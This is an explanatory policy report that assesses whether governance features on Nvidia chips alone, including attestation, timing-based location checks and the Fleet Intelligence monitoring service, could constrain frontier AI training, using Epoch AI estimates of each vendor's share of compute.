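# Whether governance features on Nvidia chips alone would constrain frontier AI training

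## What would Nvidia-only governance mean?

Governance features are functions in an AI chip, in its firmware (the low-level code that operates the device) or in its management software. They let an outside party check where the chip is and how its owner uses it, or they limit that use. They appeal to policymakers because the largest AI models need enormous numbers of specialised chips. These chips are physical goods that only a few companies can design and make, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, recounts that in October 2023 the US Commerce Department asked for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models and hinted that chips with such features might be exempt from export controls.

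Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, so it is the obvious company to start with when adding governance features to chips. Nvidia-only adoption means that Nvidia's chips carry these features and other vendors' chips do not. Whether that would constrain the training of frontier models, the largest of their time, depends on what "constrain" means and on how many chips are involved.

### Chips, training runs and fleets

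An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that makes up nearly all the work of training and running a model. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, but Google designs the TPU, Amazon the Trainium and AMD the Instinct. The size of a training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews legal thresholds including the one in the EU's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report systems above 10²⁶ FLOP, until a new administration revoked it in January 2025.

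A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is far beyond any single chip. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard reference GPU, is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At that speed, one H100 would need about 1,600 years and 50,000 of them would need twelve days. Real runs fall well short of the rated speed, and at a third of it the 50,000 chips would need five weeks.

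The chips also have to work together. Each handles part of the data or part of the model, and they continually exchange results over fast links, which is why frontier developers build very large clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 H100s as a typical number for a frontier system. That figure is probably out of date, since the paper also reported that the computation used in the largest runs had grown more than fourfold a year over the preceding decade.

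Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI does this by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, so a chip with twice the H100's rated speed counts as two. This measure is crude because it leaves out memory, networking and software, which determine how much of the rated speed a training run gets. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, which are based on reported revenue, and least confident in its Trainium estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. A cluster of 100,000 H100s is less than 1% of that, and a cluster of one million would be about 7%.

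### What the features do, and which of them exist

Attestation is a cryptographic proof of what a chip is and which firmware and settings it runs. The chip uses a secret key, fixed in the silicon at manufacture, to sign a report that a remote party can check. Ansari describes the version already in Nvidia's H100, which is part of a security package called Confidential Computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) lists Google, Huawei and the chip designer Graphcore among the companies that have built or announced versions of the same package. Nvidia designed its version to protect customers who share a cloud machine, and it offers little defence against an owner who attacks the chip physically. Ansari therefore rates attestation as near-term where it can build on this commercial technology, and as needing further research where the adversary is a state.

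Location verification checks that a chip is where its owner says it is, for example by timing its signed replies to servers at known places. CNAS said governments could implement country-level checks immediately. Ansari is a little more cautious and classes the software version as near-term.

Workload metering counts what a chip does (operations, clock cycles, memory traffic, energy) and reports totals signed by the chip, so a regulator could add up the size of a training run. The H100 already has counters for many of these quantities, but engineers added them for debugging, and software can access them through the firmware. Ansari therefore treats trustworthy metering as an unsolved problem. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough chips in service had the feature.

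Offline licensing limits computation as well as measuring it. A chip works fully only while it holds a valid licence, a signed digital file that authorises a set amount of computation on that one chip. Once the chip has done that much, according to its meter, it slows or shuts down until the owner obtains a new licence. In one design that Ansari describes, performance falls to 1%. O'Gara and colleagues cite a commercial precedent, Intel On Demand, which sells customers licences to unlock functions of Intel chips. They found that research on offline licensing for AI chips was at an early stage.

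The last feature is a limit on how many chips an operator may connect. Each chip would communicate at high speed only with an approved group of chips, which could be fixed or have a size limit that a regulator adjusts. This would restrict frontier-sized jobs without affecting small ones. The feature is only a proposal, and Ansari rates the on-chip version as speculative.

Some designs combine several functions. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study, propose one such design, a small auditable processor that monitors the accelerator from inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. In their timetable, firmware and software changes are quickest and can reach chips already in use, but they rely on those chips' existing hardware security. New hardware might take one to four years to enter all the leading designs, and then another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the older generation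 from frontier work. So for several years, the more secure features would cover only some of Nvidia's own chips.

### Four meanings of "constrain"

The claim that chip features would constrain frontier training can mean four different things, and each would require a different share of the world's chips to have those features.

The mildest constraint is making a run visible, so that a government or treaty partner learns that it is happening and how large it is. Only the chips in that run need the features if the developer wants to prove what it did, but the rest of the world's chips also matter if it wants to hide the run. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking how developers use the chips they declare and making sure there are no undeclared chips. They argue that a verification scheme is about as strong as its weakest part, because a violator will pick the route with the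 lowest chance of detection. Under Nvidia-only adoption, that route would probably be to use another vendor's chips. Baker and colleagues also describe layers of verification that do not depend on features inside the chip, such as power sensors, whistleblower programmes and intelligence work. These could expose a run on any vendor's hardware, but they are a different policy with their own drawbacks.

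Keeping chips from forbidden buyers is a separate aim. It depends mainly on what share of the chips at risk of smuggling or resale carry the features, and depends little on the size of the world's stock. A TPU that never leaves Google's own data centres is unlikely to be smuggled or resold. Partial coverage still helps, because each chip with a location check is harder to divert, whatever happens to the others. However, a location check does not limit what a chip's lawful owner trains with it.

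With a cap on the size of runs, the chips outside the scheme matter more than the chips inside it. Suppose that a developer can assemble *U* uncovered H100-equivalents, that each completes *s* operations per second, and that the run lasts *t* seconds. A cap of *C* operations then holds only if

*U* × *s* × *t* < *C*.

If the cap is 10²⁶ FLOP, a run lasts 90 days and chips sustain a third of the H100's rated speed, *U* has to stay below about 20,000, or 0.13% of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. A cap ten times higher would raise that limit to about 1.3%. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions (a run in a slower number format needs more chips), but the order of magnitude is unlikely to change.

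Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the same kind of test for inspectors, in which a data centre must show that it has too few unverified chip-hours left to carry out a violation. They add that sites with as few as 5,000 chips each might together carry out a large run, which makes it risky to exempt small facilities. The proposed agreement discussed in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) accordingly aims to locate every non-trivial cluster of AI chips, and the paper acknowledges that checks on monitored chips cannot rule out training in secret data centres. A developer also would not need to own the uncovered chips. Much of the world's AI computing power is in use outside the top laboratories, as Epoch AI notes, and some of it could be for rent.

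Stopping a run takes a feature that can act on the chip, such as licensing. The feature has to be on the chips in that run and on any others the developer could move it to, because developers save copies of a partly trained model and can try to resume training elsewhere. Stopping a single run on a known cluster may therefore require covering far less of the world's chip stock than a general cap would. But the security standard is higher. Petrie and Aarne hold that verification only requires tampering to leave evidence, whereas a guarantee about future use requires an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the controls.

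### Three kinds of developer

How much Nvidia-only governance would constrain a developer depends on where it gets its chips. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and features on Nvidia's products would not affect them. Epoch AI estimates that, because of its TPUs, Google held more AI computing power than any other company at the end of 2025.

Other developers rent or buy chips, and some use several vendors. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is by far the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, which estimates that two data centres built for Anthropic held 1.3 million Trainium2 chips in January 2026. OpenAI relies on rented capacity, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in accelerators. When a developer rents chips, their owner would install an update or apply for a licence,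 so a rule aimed at owners may affect the developer only indirectly. Ownership data don't show who trains on the chips, a gap that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) is meant to fill.

Export rules bar a third group, developers in China, from the best chips. The United States imposed sweeping controls on AI chip sales to China in October 2022 and has tightened them more than once since. These developers can still use domestic accelerators such as Huawei's, foreign chips the rules permit, computing power rented abroad, and smuggled hardware. Location verification on Nvidia chips is aimed at the smuggled hardware and does nothing about the domestic accelerators. Google and Anthropic, by contrast, may lawfully buy the best chips, so only a cap or a power to stop training runs would limit what they train.

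### The shortcut and the objection to it

The case for governing only Nvidia chips is that one company's decision, or one government order, would reach most of the market. Some of the technology needed is already in place. Chips with secure boot, a check at start-up, run only firmware signed by the manufacturer, which gives Nvidia control over them that no regulator could build from outside. Other vendors' accelerators would each need separate engineering, and Petrie and Aarne expect integrated hardware changes to take years for each type. During any delay, manufacturers would keep producing chips without the features, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that these chips become harder to deal with as their number grows. A government mainly worried about smuggling might not need to cover other vendors at all, if Nvidia's chips are the ones smugglers want.

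The argument against Nvidia-only governance is that a single fleet of other chips may be enough to escape it. Only a handful of developers work at the frontier. Each has hundreds of millions of dollars or more to spend, and they are the buyers best able to design, order or rent alternatives to Nvidia chips. The share of all chips covered can therefore be misleading. Features could cover nine in ten chips worldwide, including those used by thousands of universities and start-ups that would never have attempted a frontier run, and still leave a developer with its own accelerators free to train at whatever scale it can afford.

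## What has Nvidia already adopted?

The closest example of Nvidia-only adoption is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia announced in December 2025 as optional software for data-centre operators. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require some foreign customers to use the service to show US export officials which chips they have and where the chips are. The scheme does not cover other vendors' accelerators.

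### From optional to compulsory

Nvidia announced the software as "an opt-in, customer-installed service" and presented it as a maintenance tool that operators could use to find overheating chips, power spikes and failing parts across a large fleet. The announcement did not mention export controls. Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026, after trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN.

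Nvidia made enrolment compulsory for some cloud providers in two steps. By early November 2026, providers in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, which cited a Bloomberg report. Enrolment elsewhere was still voluntary. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require all non-US neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, to use the tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia gave smuggling and diversion as its reason. Diversion means moving a legally sold chip to a place or user that export rules forbid.

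In a press release quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, Nvidia says customers can use its Fleet Intelligence tool to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". BIS is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces US export controls. Nvidia was under pressure at the time because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about how the company's advanced chips had reached China.

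TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will apply, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that the company has given no timetable. Nvidia has some commercial leverage because it can withhold partner status and presumably future chips. One reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Nvidia says the service already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small share of those it has sold.

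### How the service works

The operator first installs an agent, a small program, on each server that holds GPUs. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code so that customers can see what it collects. According to Nvidia's *Usage*, a manual for the agent, the program checks that the server has a suitable GPU and driver. The operator then enrols the server with a token from Nvidia, and the agent begins to send data to Nvidia's cloud service.

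Most of that data is telemetry, meaning routine readings from the machine, such as how busy each GPU is, its power draw and temperature, errors, and the state of the links between chips. The agent also records details such as driver and operating system versions. It only reads data and cannot change how a GPU is set up or what it does.

The operator controls the agent and can switch off individual monitoring components, stop the program, or use a single command to delete the server's credentials and end all reporting. A dishonest operator could probably also falsify the telemetry, because the agent runs on a computer that the operator controls and Nvidia does not say that the chip signs the readings.

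Attestation is harder to fake. According to Nvidia's technical post of May 2026, the agent requests measurements of the GPU's current state, which the GPU signs using certificates held on the device. The agent sends this evidence to a separate Nvidia service, which compares it with a reference list that Nvidia produced when it built the firmware. The service then returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs the check daily, and the operator can request one at any time.

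Passing an attestation check shows that a genuine GPU with approved firmware answered the request. This would help inspectors detect one kind of fraud, the use of fake servers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers to fool inspectors after the real machines had gone to China. Such a replica could not sign an attestation report, even though it might pass a visual inspection.

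The technical post lists three generations of Nvidia chips that Fleet Intelligence supports: Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, and the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service offers attestation only on the newer two. Hopper chips can produce attestation reports, as the H100's Confidential Computing package shows, but Fleet Intelligence does not use them. For an H100, it therefore provides telemetry without cryptographic proof that the chip is the one the operator claims to have.

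All of this appears in a dashboard that Nvidia hosts and the customer logs in to. Nvidia's guides describe the customer's screens but no separate view for a government auditor. The closest equivalent is probably the inventory report, which customers can download as a spreadsheet. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, an earlier edition, customers can filter reports by period and by group of machines, and the service keeps data for 365 days unless the customer changes the setting. Reports can also include each GPU's integrity status.

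BIS could compare such a report with its own records. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can learn from export filings how many chips went to each customer over time, but not what is on site today. If a customer bought 10,000 GPUs and only 9,000 report in, the missing 1,000 may have been diverted, but they may also be broken, switched off or still in a warehouse.

Location is the weakest documented part of the system. The dashboard groups machines into "compute zones", each of which may represent a data centre, a state or a country. Nvidia's *Inventory*, a newer guide, explains that the agent passes on the zone as a label, and the agent's manual shows that the operator types in this label and may leave it blank. An operator who has moved chips to a forbidden country can keep the old label, so an audit needs independent evidence of where the chips are. Tom's Hardware reports that Fleet Intelligence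 estimates location from network delay, but Nvidia's technical post does not mention this, and TecnoAndroid notes that Nvidia has not specified how it will verify location in the audits.

### Locating a chip by timing its replies

Timing can provide that evidence because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. In optical fibre a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. In general,

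*distance* ≤ 100 km × *t*,

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds.

Real networks are slower than this because cables rarely follow a straight line, routers briefly hold data, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If a chip is 300 km from the server, the signal needs 3 milliseconds for the round trip. If other delays add 5 milliseconds, the server can conclude only that the chip is within 800 km. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to that distance.

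An operator can make the location estimate less precise by delaying a chip's reply, but cannot make a distant chip look close, because no signal travels faster than light. Radio signals in air travel about 50% faster than light in fibre, so a cautious verifier would assume that a chip replying within 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km away.

Whether this is precise enough depends on how far the server is from China. Hainan, the nearest large part of China to Singapore, is about 2,000 km away, so a reply to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds rules out China even on the cautious assumption. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds, and ordinary network and signing delays could easily exceed that. Several servers narrow the location further, because the chip must lie where all the circles overlap. O'Gara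 and colleagues cite work that uses optimisation to find the most likely position from a set of such measurements, but they do not consider network timing sufficient on its own, and Scher and Thiergart call it "relatively low precision".

Avellar and Grunewald mention a rudimentary prototype that uses timing checks to locate an H100, and write that Nvidia is developing the same method. They rate timing checks as highly effective and think the checks could be in use within about a year. However, published tests on Nvidia's chips are scarce, and public figures for how accurately the method locates an H100 are hard to find, so their rating is mainly a judgement about the design.

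The method also depends on knowing which chip responded. Otherwise an operator could ship the real GPU abroad and leave a decoy to reply to the server. The usual safeguard is the secret key inside the chip, so timing should be paired with attestation. On Hopper chips, where Fleet Intelligence does not use attestation, a fast reply might show only where the computer running the agent is.

Even a signed reply can mislead if someone has stolen the key. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that an attacker with physical access to the chip might extract the key with laboratory tools such as a focused ion beam, then install it in a decoy. This would take skill and expensive equipment, so it is a more realistic threat from a state than from an ordinary smuggler.

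Tee and Happel propose to identify each GPU by tiny manufacturing differences instead of a key. Their program makes a GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it differs from chip to chip. They tested it on 24 H200s with two challenges and ten runs of each. A single new run matched the right GPU 98.8% of the time, and the better of two runs matched it every time. The tests did not measure distance, and 24 chips is a very small sample compared with the hundreds of thousands a real system would have to tell apart.

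Combining this fingerprint with timing would be difficult. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and Tee and Happel acknowledge that an attacker might speed it up, for instance by overclocking the chip. A 1% speedup would save 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of up to 2,900 km. Location checks will therefore probably have to rely on keys for the next few years.

Timing also works only on chips that are switched on and connected. Avellar and Grunewald warn that it reveals little about chips in transit or storage. They suggest using it for initial detection, followed by video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. As part of its plan, Nvidia says it will also continue to visit customers after delivery to check that its products are where they should be.

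### Nvidia's objection to kill switches

In August 2025, only 15 months before the new requirement, Nvidia publicly opposed building controls into its chips. Its statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* responded to proposals for hardware that could disable a GPU remotely. It argued that any such mechanism would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states could exploit. Its main example was the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found basic flaws.

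In the same statement, Nvidia accepted monitoring software that was optional and controlled by the user. It said these conditions distinguished features like a phone's "find my phone" from back doors. When Nvidia announced the monitoring service in December 2025, it again denied that its GPUs had kill switches. Wccftech quoted the company as saying that no feature in its GPUs let Nvidia or any remote actor disable them.

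The 2026 requirement is consistent with most of this. Customers know about the software, install it themselves and can read its code, and it cannot turn anything off. But it will no longer be optional for non-US neoclouds. An operator may still be able to stop the software with one command, but doing so would presumably breach Nvidia's terms. Nvidia has therefore dropped the principle that monitoring should be voluntary, at least for these customers, but still objects to remote control.

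Offline licensing, one of the stronger governance features, need not be secret, so it would avoid Nvidia's complaint that a GPU might be disabled without its owner's knowledge. But Nvidia also objected to any permanent mechanism "beyond user control", and that seems to describe a chip that needs an outside party's approval to keep working. Nvidia's acceptance of compulsory reporting is therefore weak evidence that it would accept compulsory limits.

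### What the programme constrains

Fleet Intelligence is most useful for keeping chips from forbidden buyers. If the location check works as advertised, a neocloud that moves its GPUs to China would have to explain why they have stopped reporting or why their replies take too long. Even an imperfect check makes diversion riskier. But Fleet Intelligence covers only customers who enrol, and a firm set up to smuggle chips may never install the agent unless Nvidia makes enrolment a condition of delivery and verifies it.

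The service also makes training somewhat more visible, but it was not built to measure training. A year of utilisation and power records could show that thousands of GPUs in one place had been heavily used for months, but not whether they were training a model or answering users' questions, since both keep a GPU busy. The service also does not count the operations in a run, which a threshold such as 10²⁶ FLOP requires. TecnoAndroid observes that a location check does not identify the customer renting the chips.

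Fleet Intelligence does not limit the size of a training run. If the 100,000 GPUs it already monitors were all H100s in a single cluster, running at a third of their rated speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about five weeks with 16-bit arithmetic, or in half that time with 8-bit arithmetic. All of them could pass Fleet Intelligence's integrity and location checks throughout. The agent also cannot stop the run. Nvidia could refuse to sell the operator more chips, but those already installed would keep working.

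The requirement also misses most of the developers whose training runs a cap would be meant to limit. OpenAI's main suppliers of computing power are American companies, so the rule for non-US neoclouds does not appear to apply to them. It would affect frontier developers only when they rent from a foreign neocloud, and even then the neocloud would have to report on its chips but the developer could still train on them freely. Nvidia could extend the requirement to all its customers fairly quickly, since the software exists and runs on chips already in use. That would show where many more of Nvidia's GPUs are, but it would not restrict what their lawful owners train.

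## How much of the world's AI computing power is Nvidia's?

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's chips provided about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power and Google's TPUs about 18%. Extending Fleet Intelligence to every Nvidia customer would still leave out about a third of that computing power. These shares are estimates because chip companies don't consistently publish how many AI chips they sell.

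### Installed stock and new sales

Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it tracks had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its first count, from January 2026, was more than 15 million, but most of its data ended in October 2025 and sales were growing fast. The totals below add the fourth-quarter sales in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates up to September 2025, with a later correction for Amazon.

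| Vendor | Sold by end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | Share of total | Share of sales in last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 13.6 | 66% | 66% |
| Google | 3.8 | 18% | 22% |
| AMD | 1.2 | 6% | 5% |
| Amazon | 1.1 | 6% | 5% |
| Huawei | 0.7 | 3% | 3% |

Nvidia's share of new computing power stayed between 63% and 66% in every quarter of 2024 and 2025, while Google's rose from about 14% in 2024 to 21% in 2025. Google gained share mainly from AMD, which fell from 11% to 5%, and to a lesser extent from Amazon.

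Nvidia's share of the world's installed AI computing power fell from about 70% at the end of 2024 to 66% a year later. Part of that fall is probably due to gaps in the data, because Epoch AI counts Nvidia's chips from 2022 but those of AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from 2024. This makes Nvidia's share in the early years look larger than it was.

Figures for 2026 are patchier. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's total. Epoch also finds that the computing power all vendors sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth rate held through 2026, third-quarter sales totaled about 9 million H100-equivalents. TPUs would have made up about 14% of sales in the second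 quarter and 22% in the third, the same share as at the end of 2025. Google's volumes are growing quickly, but these figures don't show it steadily gaining market share.

Public estimates of Nvidia's share in 2026 are hard to find. On the same trend, the world's stock of AI computing power would have roughly doubled to 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. If Nvidia supplied 60% to 70% of the increase, it would account for 63% to 68% of the total stock, so its share is probably still about two-thirds.

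This growth is so rapid that if Nvidia had added a governance feature to every chip it sold from January 2026, the feature would cover about half of Nvidia's installed computing power by the end of September, but only about a third of the world's.

### How the estimates are made

For Nvidia, Epoch AI starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing products. It divides this revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For example, it attributes about $126 billion to the H100 and H200, which at around $30,000 each implies 4.2 million chips.

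Nvidia's own sales figures provide a check on this method. Its chief executive disclosed sales of 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs up to October 2025, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million, which is slightly high for Hopper and about 15% low for Blackwell.

Google does not disclose TPU volumes, so Epoch estimates them from Broadcom's revenue. Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips and networking, and has told investors roughly how much of that comes from custom chips. Epoch estimates that Google accounted for about $12 billion of this custom-chip revenue in 2025. To get a price per TPU, Epoch adds up the likely costs of the processor, memory and packaging, then allows for a profit margin of around 60% for Broadcom. Epoch also starts from revenue for AMD, but AMD reports its AI chips together with ordinary server processors, so Epoch has to estimate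 the split.

The estimates for Amazon and Huawei depend on weaker evidence. Epoch originally estimated total sales of Amazon's Trainium2 at about 2.5 million chips, based partly on satellite images of data centres. It cut this to 1.4 million in March 2026 after Amazon published a figure, according to Epoch AI's record of changes. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the TPUs' computing power by 36%. For Huawei, Epoch combines analysts' estimates to get about 800,000 chips in 2025. The US Commerce Department's figure was only 200,000, but it may have covered only chips made entirely within China.

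Most of the 90% intervals run from about a third below the central estimate to half above it. An error in one vendor's total changes Nvidia's share by a much smaller percentage than it changes that total. For example, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates Google's TPUs at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. If the other totals are right, Nvidia's share is 69% at the low end of that range and 64% at the high end.

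Epoch also leaves out some chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's in-house designs and those from start-ups such as Cerebras. It thinks the omitted chips probably make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. If they made up the full 10%, Nvidia's share would fall to 60%. A range of 60% to 70% is therefore reasonable for the end of 2025, and even at 70%, a very large amount of computing power runs on other vendors' chips.

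These totals count all chips delivered, not all of which are in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install. If they take six months, the figure is 12 million. The totals also include retired chips, but this probably makes little difference because sales have grown so quickly.

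### Why market share depends on the measure

In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 42% of the AI chips sold, 64% of their computing power and 79% of their value. Google's TPUs made up 32% of the chips, 21% of the computing power and 7% of the value. These percentages come from Epoch AI's sales table, with the later correction for Trainium2.

Counting chips understates Nvidia's share of computing power because its newest chips are unusually powerful. A Blackwell GPU provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents of computing power, while the TPU v6e, which made up most of Google's volume that quarter, provides slightly less than one.

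Revenue overstates Nvidia's share for a different reason, which is that Nvidia charges more for the same computing power. Epoch estimates that Nvidia's B300, a late Blackwell model, sells for $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, and that Google pays Broadcom about $4,100 for a TPU v6e, or $4,400 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's price includes a large profit on sales to outside customers, whereas Google is buying chips made to its own design. A claim that Nvidia has 80% of the market may therefore be accurate for spending but exaggerate how much training could be governed through its chips.

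Computing power is the best of these measures for assessing a limit on training, because the size of a training run is measured in operations. According to Epoch AI, the H100-equivalent is also most accurate for training, where calculation speed is usually the bottleneck. It is less suitable for inference (using a finished model to answer requests), where memory matters more.

### Who owns the chips

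According to Epoch AI, five American hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centres, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

Google held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Roughly three-quarters of Google's holding was TPUs, and Nvidia supplied most of the remaining million or so. Microsoft came second with just under 3.5 million, mainly from Nvidia, with some from AMD. Amazon had about 2.5 million, a little under half from its own chips. Meta had about 2.3 million and Oracle just over 1 million, mostly from Nvidia.

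Epoch AI assigns all TPUs to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, but Nvidia's chips are harder to divide among its customers. Nvidia has said that its largest cloud and internet customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending to divide that half among them. For 2025, it assigns about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13% to Meta and 9% each to Amazon and Google. Google and Amazon thus remained major Nvidia customers while they expanded their own chip programmes.

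Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad. Nvidia's sales of the A800, H800 and H20, which it made for China to comply with export controls, total nearly 400,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 700,000 for Huawei's chips. Governance features on Nvidia's chips would therefore not cover most of the computing power that Chinese companies legally own.

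A different method gives China a larger share. Epoch AI used customs records and domestic production data to estimate that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, and 72% in the United States. The two estimates cover different periods, and one tracks which companies bought chips while the other tracks which countries received them. China is far behind the United States in both. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

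### What frontier developers use

Owning chips and training models on them are often separate businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power, and Google and Meta use much of theirs for cloud customers, advertising and other services. In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of what five leading developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Main chips |
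|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Nvidia |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | TPU |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Trainium, TPU and Nvidia |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Nvidia |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Nvidia |

The OpenAI estimate has the best evidence. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the mix of products Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave almost the same answer. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a memo to investors from OpenAI, a competitor. The Google DeepMind and Meta figures are uncertain because neither parent company publishes how much computing power it gives its AI laboratory.

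Together the five developers used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million probably in operation. They used only some of this for training. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving users.

Nvidia seems to supply a slightly smaller share of these developers' computing power than of the world's. The three that rely mainly on Nvidia used about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or 55% of the group's total. Including Anthropic's Nvidia chips would raise that share, but probably by no more than 10 percentage points, since Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's fleet. Nvidia's worldwide share of two-thirds may therefore overstate how much frontier computing power Nvidia-only features would cover.

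### How much Fleet Intelligence could cover

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's table implies that Nvidia sold about 9.5 million data-centre GPUs between the start of 2022 and October 2025, so the service's share is

100,000 ÷ 9,500,000 ≈ 1.1%.

The monitored chips are probably a smaller share now, because Nvidia has sold many more chips since then. If Nvidia kept supplying about 65% of new computing power through September 2026, and its average new chip was as powerful as a Blackwell, it would have sold about 16 million GPUs since 2022. The monitored chips would then be 0.6% of the total.

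Enrolling every GPU that the service supports would greatly increase coverage, leaving out only the older A100 and its version for China, the A800. The next table shows how much of Nvidia's sales could be covered up to October 2025, before its newest generation, Vera Rubin, went on sale.

| GPUs enrolled | Share of Nvidia's chips | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1% | 1–2% |
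| All Hopper and Blackwell | 89% | 97% |
| All except versions made for China | 72% | 94% |
| Blackwell only | 27% | 56% |

Including the Chinese versions adds many chips but little computing power, because Nvidia sold about 1.5 million H20s and each provides only 0.15 H100-equivalents. Which chip generations are included matters much more. Fleet Intelligence does not offer attestation on Hopper chips, so a scheme that accepted only attested chips would have covered little more than half of Nvidia's computing power in October 2025, though that share rises as Nvidia sells newer chips.

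The table also assumes that every owner takes part, but Nvidia's requirement covers only neoclouds outside the United States. If 72% of the world's AI computing power is in the United States and 10% is in China, all other countries have about 18%. Some of that is presumably in data centres run by American hyperscalers, which the requirement doesn't cover. The requirement therefore probably covers well under a fifth of the world's AI computing power, unless foreign neoclouds keep large numbers of chips in the United States.

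Even with complete enrolment, governance features on Nvidia chips would have left computing power equivalent to about 7 million H100s uncovered at the end of 2025, nearly all of it in other vendors' chips. Google's TPUs alone were equivalent to 3.8 million H100s. About 20,000 H100s could break a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, so Google's TPUs had about 190 times the computing power needed to do so.

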